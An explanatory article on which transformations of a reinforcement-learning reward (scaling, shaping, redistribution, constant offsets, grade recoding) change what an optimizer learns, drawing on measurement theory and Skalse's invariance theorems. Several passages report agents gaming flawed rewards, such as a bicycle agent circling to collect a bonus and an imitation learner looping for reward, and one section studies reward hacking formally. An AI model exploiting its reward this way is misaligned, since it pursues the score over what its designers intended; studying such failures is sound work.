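# Which transformations of a reward signal change what an optimizer learns

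## What does a reward number measure?

In reinforcement learning, a person or a program scores what a computer system does, and training adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This method is used to train game-playing agents, robots and large language models. Engineers seldom use the raw scores. They shift them to average zero, divide them by their spread, cap the extreme ones, take logarithms and add several together, usually on the assumption that the system will still learn the same thing. That assumption sometimes holds exactly and sometimes fails badly. Working out when it holds requires a theory of what the original scores measure. Psychologists and statisticians have had such a theory, the theory of measurement scales, since the 1940s, but Perrier (2025) complains in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that people who evaluate AI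 systems rarely engage with it.

### Rewards, returns and updates

A delivery robot at a junction can go left or right. A *reward* is the number it receives for one step (for a language model, often for a whole answer). The left route gives a reward of 2 immediately and nothing afterwards. The right route gives −1 immediately and 5 on the next step. The *return* of a route is the sum of its rewards, with later ones possibly discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the left route has a return of 2 and the right route has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. The robot's *policy* is the rule, usually probabilistic, by which it chooses a route. If it currently goes right one time in four, its *expected return* is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3.5 = 2.375. Training is meant to raise this average.

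A common way to raise it is the *policy-gradient update*. The robot tries a route, and the procedure nudges the policy's parameters so as to make that route more or less likely, in proportion to how well it went. "How well" normally means the *advantage*, which is the return minus a baseline such as the current average. Right has an advantage of 3.5 − 2.375 = 1.125 and left has −0.375, so right becomes more likely. If one parameter θ sets the probability p of going right, through p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), the average push on θ comes to

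p(1 − p) × (return of right − return of left) = 0.25 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 0.28.

The average update depends on the returns only through the difference between them. The baseline, which is used to reduce noise, cancels out of the average, and so would any constant added to both returns. Multiplying both returns by ten, however, makes the average update ten times as large.

Much current training of language models uses a variant of this, Group Relative Policy Optimization or *GRPO*, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeekMath model. Older methods trained a second network to estimate the baseline. GRPO, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets it out, drops that network and takes the baseline from the answers themselves. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, a checker or a reward model scores each, and the advantage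 of answer i is

A(i) = (reward of i − group mean) / (group standard deviation + δ),

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage means only that the answer scored above its group's mean. In the words of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the advantage is "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers". The full method also limits how far one update can move the policy, and adds a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from a starting policy, with a coefficient β that sets its strength.

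If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.433, and the advantages are about 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Four robot trips with returns of 3.5, 2, 2 and 2 would give the same advantages. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the advantages also depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. The other common convention divides by one less than the group size, which would give the same four answers advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.

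### Four kinds of scale

Whether it makes sense to subtract and average rewards, as all of this arithmetic does, depends on where the numbers came from. The classic account of that dependence came out of a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. The British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee on the question in 1932, and after seven years its members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" means. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, who had co-authored the loudness scale that the committee used as its test case, responded with a classification of scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He proposed that measurement is any assignment of numerals to things by a rule. Different rules produce different kinds of scale, and each kind is defined by its *admissible transformations*, the changes to the numbers that leave them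 serving the same purpose as before.

| Scale | What the numbers convey | Admissible transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Order as well | Any strictly increasing function | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Relative size of differences as well | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | Temperature in Celsius |
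| Ratio | Ratios as well, from a fixed zero | x → ax, with a > 0 | Length, weight |

The more information a scale carries, the fewer transformations preserve it. Squaring positive ordinal grades does no harm because it preserves their order. Stevens observed that if positive numbers still serve their purpose after being squared, they were not on an interval scale.

Under the standard definition, given in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025), a statement is *meaningful* if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the scales in it. "Today is twice as hot as yesterday" is not meaningful, because it is true of 80 and 40 degrees Fahrenheit but false of the same temperatures in Celsius, 26.67 and 4.44. A meaningful statement can still be false. "I weigh a thousand times what I did last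 year" is meaningful because it is false whether weight is measured in kilograms or pounds.

Suppose a judge grades answers as poor, fair or good and records the grades as 1, 2 and 3. System A gives three fair answers. System B gives two poor answers and one good one.

| | Grades | Mean, coded 1, 2, 3 | Mean, coded 1, 2, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | fair, fair, fair | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| System B | poor, poor, good | 1.67 | 4.00 |

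If the judge meant to convey only an order, the two codings are equally faithful, but A has the higher mean under one and B under the other. The statement "A has the higher mean grade" is therefore not meaningful for ordinal grades. Comparing medians is meaningful, because A's median is fair and B's is poor under any increasing code. But the median is of little help here, because a standard optimizer maximises expected return, which is a mean. If the optimizer is given ordinal grades, the arbitrary choice of code determines whether it selects A or B.

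Recoding answers while keeping their order can make a difference between groups statistically significant without reversing it. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (Williams, 2021) compares the life satisfaction of two pet owners with that of two people without pets. With the four answers coded 4, 3, 2 and 1, a t-test finds no significant difference between the groups (p = .106). Recoding the same answers as 1002, 1000, 1 and 0 makes the difference highly significant (p < .001). A test that uses only ranks gives p = .33 for both codings.

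### Gambles turn an order into intervals

The usual account of when the gaps between grades are meaningful comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who studied preferences among lotteries, meaning gambles that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. They required four things of a person's preferences. First, given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Second, someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Third, someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip for an apple or chocolate to the same coin flip for a banana or chocolate. Fourth, if one outcome ranks between two others, there are some odds at which the person is indifferent between getting it for sure and gambling on the other two.

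If and only if all four hold, one can assign each outcome a number, its *utility*, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique up to a *positive affine transformation*, which multiplies them all by the same positive constant and adds the same constant to each. In Stevens's terms, utility is on an interval scale. Choices between gambles give meaning to the gaps between utilities. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) show in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that "A beats B by as much as C beats D" means the person is indifferent between two coin flips, one between A and D and the other between B and C.

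The two codings of the judge's grades therefore imply different preferences. Coding them 1, 2, 3 implies that a certain fair answer is worth the same as an even chance of a good or a poor one. Coding them 1, 2, 10 implies that a certain fair answer is worth only a one-in-nine chance of a good one, with a poor one otherwise. A judge could hold either view, and a ranking alone isn't enough to tell which.

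Reinforcement learning needs something more, because it adds up rewards given at each step instead of scoring a whole outcome at once. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of these rewards. Bowling and colleagues investigated exactly what must be true of a goal for this to work. They treat a goal as a preference among lotteries over *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions. The four conditions above are enough to define one kind of reward, in which each step's reward is the utility it adds to the history so far. But that reward may depend on the entire history, so computing it can require a complete memory.

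For a reward that depends on the latest step alone, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition. Take two histories and put the same extra step t at the front of both. The strength of preference between them must then shrink by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, which depends on the step and not on the histories. This factor is the discount. Given all five conditions (and only then), there is a reward r such that

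worth of a history = r(first step) + γ(first step) × worth of the rest,

and r is unique up to a positive scale factor.

Under the theorem, adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the preferences it represents, because the value of the empty history, in which nothing happens, is fixed at zero. Without discounting, adding 1 to every step adds 5 to a five-step history and 2 to a two-step one, which can reverse their order. So utility over whole histories is on an interval scale, while the reward per step is, in this setting, on a ratio scale. The theorem concerns preferences among all conceivable histories, but many of those comparisons don't matter in a particular environment, so further changes can be harmless there. One example is *potential shaping*, which adds to each step the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one.

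Some ordinary goals fail the conditions. Suppose a robot's goal is to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its expected battery balance at or above zero. Plan A makes one delivery and leaves the balance at zero. Plan B makes three but leaves the balance at minus one, which breaks the constraint, so A is better. Now suppose a coin flip decides between each plan and an hour of recharging, which makes no deliveries and gains one unit. The flip with B averages 1.5 deliveries and a balance of zero, while the flip with A averages only 0.5 deliveries. The flip with B is therefore better, even though A is better than B and both flips have the same alternative. Bowling and colleagues use a case of this form to show that constrained goals can violate the apple-and-banana condition. Maximising an expected sum of rewards cannot reproduce such a goal, whatever the reward numbers are and however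 they are transformed.

### The numbers don't remember where they came from

Statisticians have objected to Stevens almost from the start. The most famous objection is a humorous story Frederic Lord told in 1953, about a professor who sells shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine. The freshmen complain that their numbers are too low. A statistician averages the numbers, runs a test and finds that such a low mean is very unlikely to be due to chance. The professor protests that shirt numbers are only names and can't be averaged. The statistician answers that the numbers "don't remember where they came from". He correctly concludes that someone tampered with the machine, using a calculation that Stevens's rules forbid.

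In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) generalize this point, arguing that scale type depends on the question being asked, not on the data. At a reception with numbered raffle tickets, a guest used the winning number, 126, first as a label to check her ticket and then as a count, when she remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room. They also argue, following the statistician John Tukey, that real scales are often nearly interval, so treating them as mere rankings discards useful information. Even Stevens allowed a "pragmatic sanction" for averaging ordinal data, because it often leads to fruitful results.

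The best reply accepts much of this. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, point out that Lord's conclusion was about the machine's bias towards low numbers, and that this bias is on an interval scale whatever the shirt numbers convey about the players. Lord himself conceded, a year after his original paper, that an unambiguous conclusion about an ordinal property requires methods that use only ranks. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, likewise holds that the precise question determines which invariances the data need.

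The question for rewards is whether the optimizer would have learned different behaviour if the designer had written 10 instead of 3. Nobody needs to settle which statistics are permissible, since the optimizer will average whatever rewards it receives. Velleman and Wilkinson quote Louis Guttman's remark that data analysis requires no permission, only a loss function to minimise. That works well for an analyst, who can choose a loss that suits the purpose of the study. In reinforcement learning, the reward already serves as the loss function, so arbitrary numbers in the reward become part of the objective.

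Williams also reports the objection that a researcher who codes answers 1 to 4 may not care what would happen under some outlandish recoding. A designer can say the same if they judged the gaps to be equal and didn't just use the first integers that came to mind. The judgement doesn't have to be exact. In the example of the two systems, B overtakes A only when the code for "good" exceeds 4, so anyone confident that the step from fair to good is less than twice the step from poor to fair can safely average. Velleman and Wilkinson recommend a similar approach, in which the researcher reaches a conclusion and then checks whether it is reasonable to expect the data to have the scale that conclusion requires.

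### Four meanings of "what is learned"

Whether a transformation changes what an optimizer learns depends on what "learns" means, and it can mean at least four things. A transformation can change what is learned in one sense but not in another, even for an assistant that can give a poor, fair or good answer, with rewards 1, 2 and 3.

One candidate is the set of best policies. If the assistant can give a good answer every time, doing so is best under the codes 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 10, and under any other increasing code. But if it can only behave like system A or system B, the recoding changes the best policy too.

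A stricter candidate is the ranking of all policies, which matters because training often stops well short of the best one. Bowling and colleagues credit earlier work by David Abel and others with treating a set of acceptable policies and an ordering of policies as separate kinds of goal. If poor, fair and good earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3, a policy that picks poor or good with equal probability averages 2, the same as one that is always fair. If good earns 10 instead, the mixed policy averages 5.5 and ranks above the always-fair policy, although the always-good policy is best in both cases.

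Then there is the optimum under a penalty. With a KL penalty the best policy no longer gives the top answer every time. It gives each answer with probability proportional to

(probability under the starting policy) × e^(reward/β).

With equal starting probabilities and β = 1, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 lead to good answers 67% of the time. Doubling the rewards to 2, 4 and 6 raises this to 87%. Doubling is an admissible transformation on every one of Stevens's scales and preserves the ranking of policies by expected reward, but it changes the result here because the penalty has its own units and did not double with the rewards. Doubling β as well restores the 67%. Adding a constant to all three rewards does not change the result.

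Finally, transforming the rewards can change the path that training takes, which depends on the update rule as much as on the goal. Doubling the rewards doubles the plain policy gradient but hardly changes GRPO's advantages, because the standard deviation they are divided by also doubles. A change that preserves the best policy can also stop training from ever finding it. Suppose the assistant gives a good answer once in a hundred tries, and the designer replaces the rewards 1, 2, 3 for poor, fair and good answers with 0, 0, 1. Always giving a good answer is still the best policy, but a group of eight answers has a 92% chance of containing no good ones, and then all eight rewards are equal. As *RePO* (2025) notes, every advantage is then zero, so the group contributes nothing to learning from reward. Under the original rewards, any group with a mixture of poor and fair answers would have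 pushed the policy towards fair ones.

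## Which changes leave the ranking of all policies intact?

When an optimizer maximises expected return, with no KL penalty and no standardising of advantages, three changes to the reward keep all policies in the same order in a fixed environment: multiplying it by a positive constant, applying potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of a single action. Any combination of these also keeps the order, and no other change does. Joar Skalse co-wrote most of the papers that led to this result.

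The results concern a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning, with finitely many states and actions. In each state the system takes an action and moves to a next state, and the reward may depend on the current state, the action and the next state. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and the action. The model also has a discount factor γ and a distribution of starting states.

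Positive scaling multiplies every policy's expected return by the same constant, so no two policies change places.

### Shaping and the telescoping sum

Designers often add bonuses for progress, because an optimizer that gets no reward until it reaches a goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything. But these bonuses can encourage the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm gave an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle a bonus for riding towards a goal, but no penalty for riding away. It rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the bonus on every lap.

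Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to bonuses that do not come from a *potential*. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, with zero for any state that ends the episode. Potential shaping replaces the reward for moving from state s to state s′ with

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back costs a matching charge. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extras add up to

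[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. With a discount below 1, γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches 0 as n grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). A policy can't influence where it starts, so shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, the negative of the average starting potential.

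Suppose a delivery robot has three states: the depot, an alley and the customer, where the episode ends. Taking the main road from the depot straight to the customer earns 7. Entering the alley from the depot earns −1, going back earns −1, and going on from the alley to the customer earns 10. The discount is 0.9. If the potential is 2 at the depot, 8 in the alley and 0 at the customer, the shaped rewards are −1 + 0.9 × 8 − 2 = 4.2 for entering the alley, −1 + 0.9 × 2 − 8 = −7.2 for going back, 2 for reaching the customer from the alley, and 5 for taking the main road.

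| Route from the depot | Original return | With shaping | With the alley bonus but no charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alley, then customer | 8.00 | 6.00 | 13.20 |
| Main road | 7.00 | 5.00 | 7.00 |
| Alley, back to depot, alley, customer | 4.58 | 2.58 | 13.99 |
| Back and forth for ever | −10.00 | −12.00 | 17.37 |

Shaping lowers every return by 2, which is the depot's potential. In the last column, the robot gets the same bonus of 5.2 for entering the alley but none of the penalties. With nothing to offset the bonus, its worst route becomes its best, for the same reason that the cyclist rode in circles.

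The cancellation is incomplete if episodes are cut off after n steps, because the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains and depends on the policy. Without discounting, this term doesn't shrink as n grows. For that case, Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, therefore requires that every policy eventually reach a single final state whose potential is zero.

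Any potential preserves the ranking, so designers can choose one that speeds up learning. The ideal potential is the best return obtainable from each state, which in the example is 8 at the depot and 10 in the alley. With those potentials the two best moves earn exactly 0, while taking the main road earns −1 and turning back earns −3.8, so the robot can detect a mistake from a single step. Designers rarely know these values in advance, but they can estimate them. In one of the 1999 experiments, on a grid where each step cost 1 and moves succeeded 80% of the time, the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Shaping with such estimates cut learning time substantially. This gain isn't guaranteed. On a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginally faster learning, though learning was less sensitive to the scale of the shaped rewards.

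In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora explains why shaping can change the speed of learning without changing its target. Many algorithms keep a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. Shaping in effect sets the initial estimates, because a learner that starts with the potentials as its estimates makes the same updates throughout training as one that starts without them and receives the shaping rewards.

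The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace shaping to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1938 work on training animals, and credit Porteus with a similar theorem in 1975. The 1999 paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* adds a converse. Any change other than shaping and positive scaling can make a suboptimal policy look best, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. A designer who knows the dynamics can safely make another kind of change.

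### Moving reward between outcomes

Suppose the robot has arrived and can either knock or leave the parcel with a neighbour. The customer is at home 80% of the time. Knocking earns 10 if the customer answers and 0 if not, an average of 8, and leaving the parcel always earns 7. Now the designer changes the rewards for knocking to 5 for an answer and 20 for no answer. The average is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20, which is still 8. The robot has no control over whether the customer is at home, so every policy has the same expected return as before, even though a failed delivery now earns four times as much as a successful one.

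*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines *S′-redistribution*, where S′ stands for the next state, as any change to the reward that preserves its average over possible next states for each action in each state. This includes arbitrary changes to the reward for transitions that cannot happen. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute.

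### Why there are no others

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies the same way in an environment if and only if a combination of positive scaling, potential shaping with that environment's discount, and redistribution with that environment's dynamics turns one into the other. The theorem assumes that the system can reach every state.

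The proof rests on the fact that expected return is linear in how often a policy does each thing. The *visit count* of an action in a state is the expected number of times the policy takes it there, with later visits discounted. On the alley route, the robot enters the alley once, immediately, for a count of 1, and goes on to the customer one step later, for a count of 0.9. Its return is −1 × 1 + 10 × 0.9 = 8. In general,

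expected return = sum over all states and actions of (visit count × average reward).

The dynamics and the policy determine the visit counts, and the reward supplies only the weights.

Suppose two rewards rank all policies alike. The expected return under one must then be an increasing function of the expected return under the other. Since both are linear in the same visit counts, this function has to be a straight line, so that

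second return = a × first return + b, with a > 0.

Scaling accounts for the factor a, and shaping accounts for the constant b, because a potential of −b in the starting states and 0 elsewhere adds b to every policy's return. Any remaining difference between the two rewards doesn't change any policy's return. The remaining step is to show that only shaping and redistribution can change a reward without changing any policy's return.

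Skalse and Abate show this by counting dimensions. Setting redistribution aside, a reward is a table with one number for each action in each state, so three states and two actions give six numbers. A policy's return depends on how often it takes each action in each state. These visit counts can't vary freely, because a system can leave a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. The policies' returns therefore determine only four combinations of the six numbers, leaving two directions in which the reward can change without affecting any policy's return. Potentials that average zero over the starting states account for both directions.

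The ranking of policies determines expected return up to a positive affine transformation, as on an interval scale. It determines less than the preferences among lotteries that von Neumann and Morgenstern considered. Preferences among all lotteries over whole episodes include a comparison between a certain answer at the door and a certain non-answer. Redistribution would change that comparison but not the ranking of policies, because none of the robot's policies can guarantee either outcome.

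### Keeping only the best policies

A designer who cares only about the best policies has far more freedom. In the 2023 invariance paper, Skalse and colleagues characterise all the changes that keep exactly the same optimal policies, which they call *optimality-preserving transformations*. The recipe is to choose any new value Ψ(s) for each state, and then any rewards for which

average of [new reward + γΨ(next state)] ≤ Ψ(s),

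with equality for the actions that were already optimal and strict inequality for all others. The inequality says nothing about how far the other actions fall short, so their order is up for grabs.

In the three-state example, lowering the reward for the main road from 7 to −50 is such a change. The best route still goes through the alley, with a return of 8. But suppose the robot hasn't yet learned to go on from the alley to the customer, and always turns back. At the depot, it can then either take the main road or go back and forth to the alley forever. Going back and forth has a return of −10 under both rewards. The main road has a return of 7 under the original reward, so training would push the robot onto it, but −50 under the altered reward, so training would push the robot into the alley instead. If training stops there, the two rewards produce robots that behave very differently,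 even though the same route is optimal under both.

Skalse and colleagues suggest preserving the whole ranking for this reason. They also consider optimizers that receive an *entropy bonus*, a term added to the reward to keep the choice of action unpredictable. The bonus is closely related to the KL penalty, and as with that penalty, scaling the original reward but not the added term can change the outcome.

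| Change to the reward | Optimal policies | Ranking of all policies | Best policy with an entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Same | Same | Same |
| Redistribution over next states | Same | Same | Same |
| Positive scaling | Same | Same | Can differ |
| Any other optimality-preserving change | Same | Differs | Differs |

### Why a simplified reward reverses something

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when one reward can replace another so that some policies of different quality become tied but no worse policy ranks above a better one. They call two rewards *hackable* if some policy has a higher expected return than another under one reward but a lower expected return under the other, and *unhackable* if no such pair of policies exists. Ties don't count as reversals.

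"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this reward is unhackable, which means that no set of rooms earns more than another while being worth less to the owner. Rewarding only the attic would make it hackable, because cleaning the attic alone would earn more than cleaning both other rooms. Ignoring differences in the rooms' value can also be harmless or not, depending on how large they are. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning the attic and bedroom earns 2 and cleaning the kitchen earns only 1, although the kitchen is worth more than the other two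 together.

These conclusions change when the robot can act at random. One pair that seemed safe had true values of 1, 1 and 1 and rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Cleaning the attic with probability one half has an expected reward and true value of 0.5. Cleaning the kitchen for certain has a lower reward, 0, but a higher true value, 1, so reward and true value rank these two policies in opposite orders.

Two rewards are unhackable if they never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two unhackable rewards rank all policies identically if neither makes all policies equal.

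The argument is easiest for policies that can flip a coin at the start and remember the result. If two rewards are unhackable, some policy must be best under both, since otherwise the two rewards would rank the best policy under one and the best under the other in opposite orders. Likewise, some policy must be worst under both. Mixtures of these two policies get steadily better under both rewards as the chance of playing the best policy rises. Suppose another policy, X, ties with the mixture that plays the best policy 70% of the time under the first reward, but with the 40% mixture under the second. Then X is better than the 55% mixture under the first reward and worse than it under the second. To avoid such a reversal, every policy must tie with the same mixture under both rewards, so the rankings are identical.

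Policies without memory need a different proof, because mixing their action probabilities isn't the same as mixing the policies. In a hallway, a single coin flip between "always left" and "always right" takes the robot to one end, while a new flip at every step makes it move back and forth. The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is linear in its visit counts. The visit counts of these policies fill a solid region of space, and the policies with equal return under a given reward lie on a flat sheet through it. If the sheets for two rewards cross at an angle, moving from the crossing into the wedge between them can raise one return while lowering the other. Two rewards that rank these policies identically must therefore have the same sheets.

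The same proof applies to any set of policies that contains a solid region, however small. So the result still holds if we consider only policies within a narrow margin of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

This explains what went wrong when the designer in the earlier example replaced rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for poor, fair and good answers with 0, 0 and 1. The change merged poor with fair, but it also reversed the ranking of some policies. A policy that gives 60% poor and 40% good answers averages 1.8 under the original rewards, below the 2 of a policy that always gives fair answers. Under the new rewards, it averages 0.4 and the always-fair policy averages 0. When an optimizer can randomise, rounding or merging grades always changes how some policies rank, as well as removing detail.

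With a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, partial agreement is possible again. Skalse and colleagues show that if at least two policies differ in their visit counts, every reward has an unhackable partner that neither ranks all policies the same way as the original nor makes them all equal. One can gradually change a non-constant reward into its negative without ever making all policies equal. Along the way, some pair of policies that the original reward ranked must become tied before any pair reverses.

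A *simplification* is stricter, because it may make policies tie but may not separate policies that were already tied. Rewarding all three rooms equally when they are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 is a simplification. Ignoring the kitchen when all three are worth 1 isn't, since it separates the attic from the kitchen, which were tied. A finite set of policies always allows a simplification that keeps some distinctions if the set has at least two members and no ties, but many existing ties can rule one out. Even when such a simplification exists, a designer may have few options. An environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, which could conceivably be ordered in 24 ways. Reward functions can produce only 12 of these orderings, and in each of the 12 a designer can merge exactly one pair of policies without making all four equal.

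The theorem is less alarming than it may sound, because two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and however unlikely the optimizer is to reach those policies. The 2022 paper calls the definition "arguably too strict". For example, a policy that solves climate change but earns little for washing dishes would count as evidence of hackability, though a dishwashing robot is unlikely to find it. The practical question is which policies training can reach. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers only two policies, a reference policy and the one that is optimal for the repaired reward, and proves that the repaired and true rewards are unhackable over that pair. The guarantee does not cover policies that training passes through between the two.

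### When the environment changes

Whether two of the three safe changes preserve the ranking depends on the environment. Suppose the robot from the doorstep example moves to a district where customers are at home only half the time. Under the original rewards, knocking now averages 5, so the neighbour option, at 7, is better. Under the redistributed rewards of 5 and 20, knocking averages 12.5 and is the better option, even though the two sets of rewards gave identical rankings in the old district.

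In the invariance paper, Skalse and colleagues show that there is no limit to how bad this can get. For any reward, any two sets of dynamics, and any table of numbers for the actions in each state, there is a redistribution that changes nothing under the first dynamics but gives exactly the average rewards in the table under the second, for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed. The result relies on rewards that depend on the next state. It is mostly a problem for rewards that a system infers from behaviour in one environment, because that behaviour is as consistent with 10 and 0 as with 5 and 20, whereas a designer who writes the reward by hand knows which was intended.

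Shaping works across a wider range of environments. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that it keeps the same optimal policies under any dynamics and any distribution of starting states. But it depends on the discount, which designers often choose somewhat arbitrarily. In the three-state example, lowering the discount from 0.9 to 0.7 makes the main road the better route under the original rewards, with a return of 7 against 6 for the alley. Under the rewards shaped for a discount of 0.9, the alley still has the higher return, 5.6 against 5.

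## When does adding or multiplying by a constant change behaviour?

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant never changes the order of policies by expected return. Adding a constant sometimes does, depending on how long episodes last. With a discount factor γ, adding c to each step of an episode that lasts T steps raises its return by

c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ),

or by cT without discounting. If all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same amount. If episodes never end, every policy gains c/(1 − γ). In both cases the order stays as it was. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the general rule: a constant is harmless if, from each state, all possible continuations have the same length. Trouble can start when the system's own behaviour determines when the episode ends.

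### An episode the robot can end

A delivery robot has three options. Finishing the delivery takes 3 steps and gives a reward of 10. Wandering lasts 20 steps, until time runs out, and gives 0. Quitting takes 1 step and gives 0. Rewards are not discounted.

| Behaviour | Steps | Original return | Adding 1 per step | Subtracting 6 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 3 | 10 | 13 | −8 |
| Wander | 20 | 0 | 20 | −120 |
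| Quit | 1 | 0 | 1 | −6 |

Adding 1 to the reward at each step makes wandering the best option, and subtracting 6 to hurry the robot along makes quitting the best. With a constant c added at each step, finishing returns 10 + 3c, wandering returns 20c and quitting returns c, so finishing is best only while c is between −5 and 10/17 (about 0.59). Subtracting 1 per step keeps finishing best and also breaks the tie between wandering and quitting.

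Doubling the rewards would double all three returns without changing their order. So when behaviour affects the length of an episode, the reward per step is on a ratio scale. Its zero is meaningful because a step with a reward of 0 leaves the robot exactly as well off as if the episode had ended without that step. Bowling and colleagues derived the same scale type from preferences among histories.

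Adding c to every step is also potential shaping, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. This breaks the condition that states which end the episode have a potential of zero. A designer can fix this in the example by also adding c for each unused step, up to the limit of 20, so that all three options gain 20c.

A system that infers rewards from people's choices between equally long clips of behaviour can easily lose the reward's zero point, because adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both clips' totals by the same amount. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that the arbitrary constant can then determine whether ending the episode looks desirable. One remedy it gives is to make episodes of varying length continue forever in a state where the reward is 0.

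### Survival bias in imitation learning

In *adversarial imitation learning*, the same failure arises without anyone adding a constant. The system learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. A classifier called the *discriminator* estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the system, and steps that look more like the expert's get a higher reward. Two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D) and log D. Both increase with D, so they rank steps in the same order. But the first is never negative and the second is never positive. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the first therefore favours long episodes and the second short ones, whatever the expert did.

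In their example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. A rival policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and only then to the goal. Moving from state 1 to state 2 makes up half of the steps under both policies, so the best discriminator gives it D = 1/2. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the rival's, so D = (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. The expert never goes back, so that step has D = 0. With natural logarithms, −log(1 − D) gives rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0 for these steps. At a discount of 0.99, the direct route returns

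0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78,

while the detour returns

0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 ≈ 2.44.

The system does better by going round the loop than by copying the expert. With these rewards, the direct route is better only if the discount factor is below about 0.73, which is far below the usual values.

Kostrikov and colleagues then trained a policy with no imitation signal on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose true reward includes a bonus for staying up. They fixed an untrained discriminator at D = 0.5, so the training reward, −log(1 − D), was 0.69 at every step. The policy reached a true return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and outperformed a policy trained to copy the demonstrations directly. A good score on a task like this is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned anything from the expert, because a positive constant reward can account for much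 of the score.

The same formula, −log(1 − D), failed where speed mattered. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks in as few frames as possible, or push one block next to another. Given 600 demonstrations that people had recorded in virtual reality, the arm completely failed to learn the expert's behaviour.

Using log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative, doesn't solve the problem. Early in training the discriminator easily tells the learner from the expert, so most rewards are negative, and systems often learn to end the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues instead extended each episode with a state that the system never leaves, and let the discriminator learn a reward for being there. If the expert finishes quickly, being in that state can earn a reward. The demonstrations then determine the value of ending an episode, rather than the sign of the formula.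 With this and other changes to the training method, the arm quickly learned both tasks.

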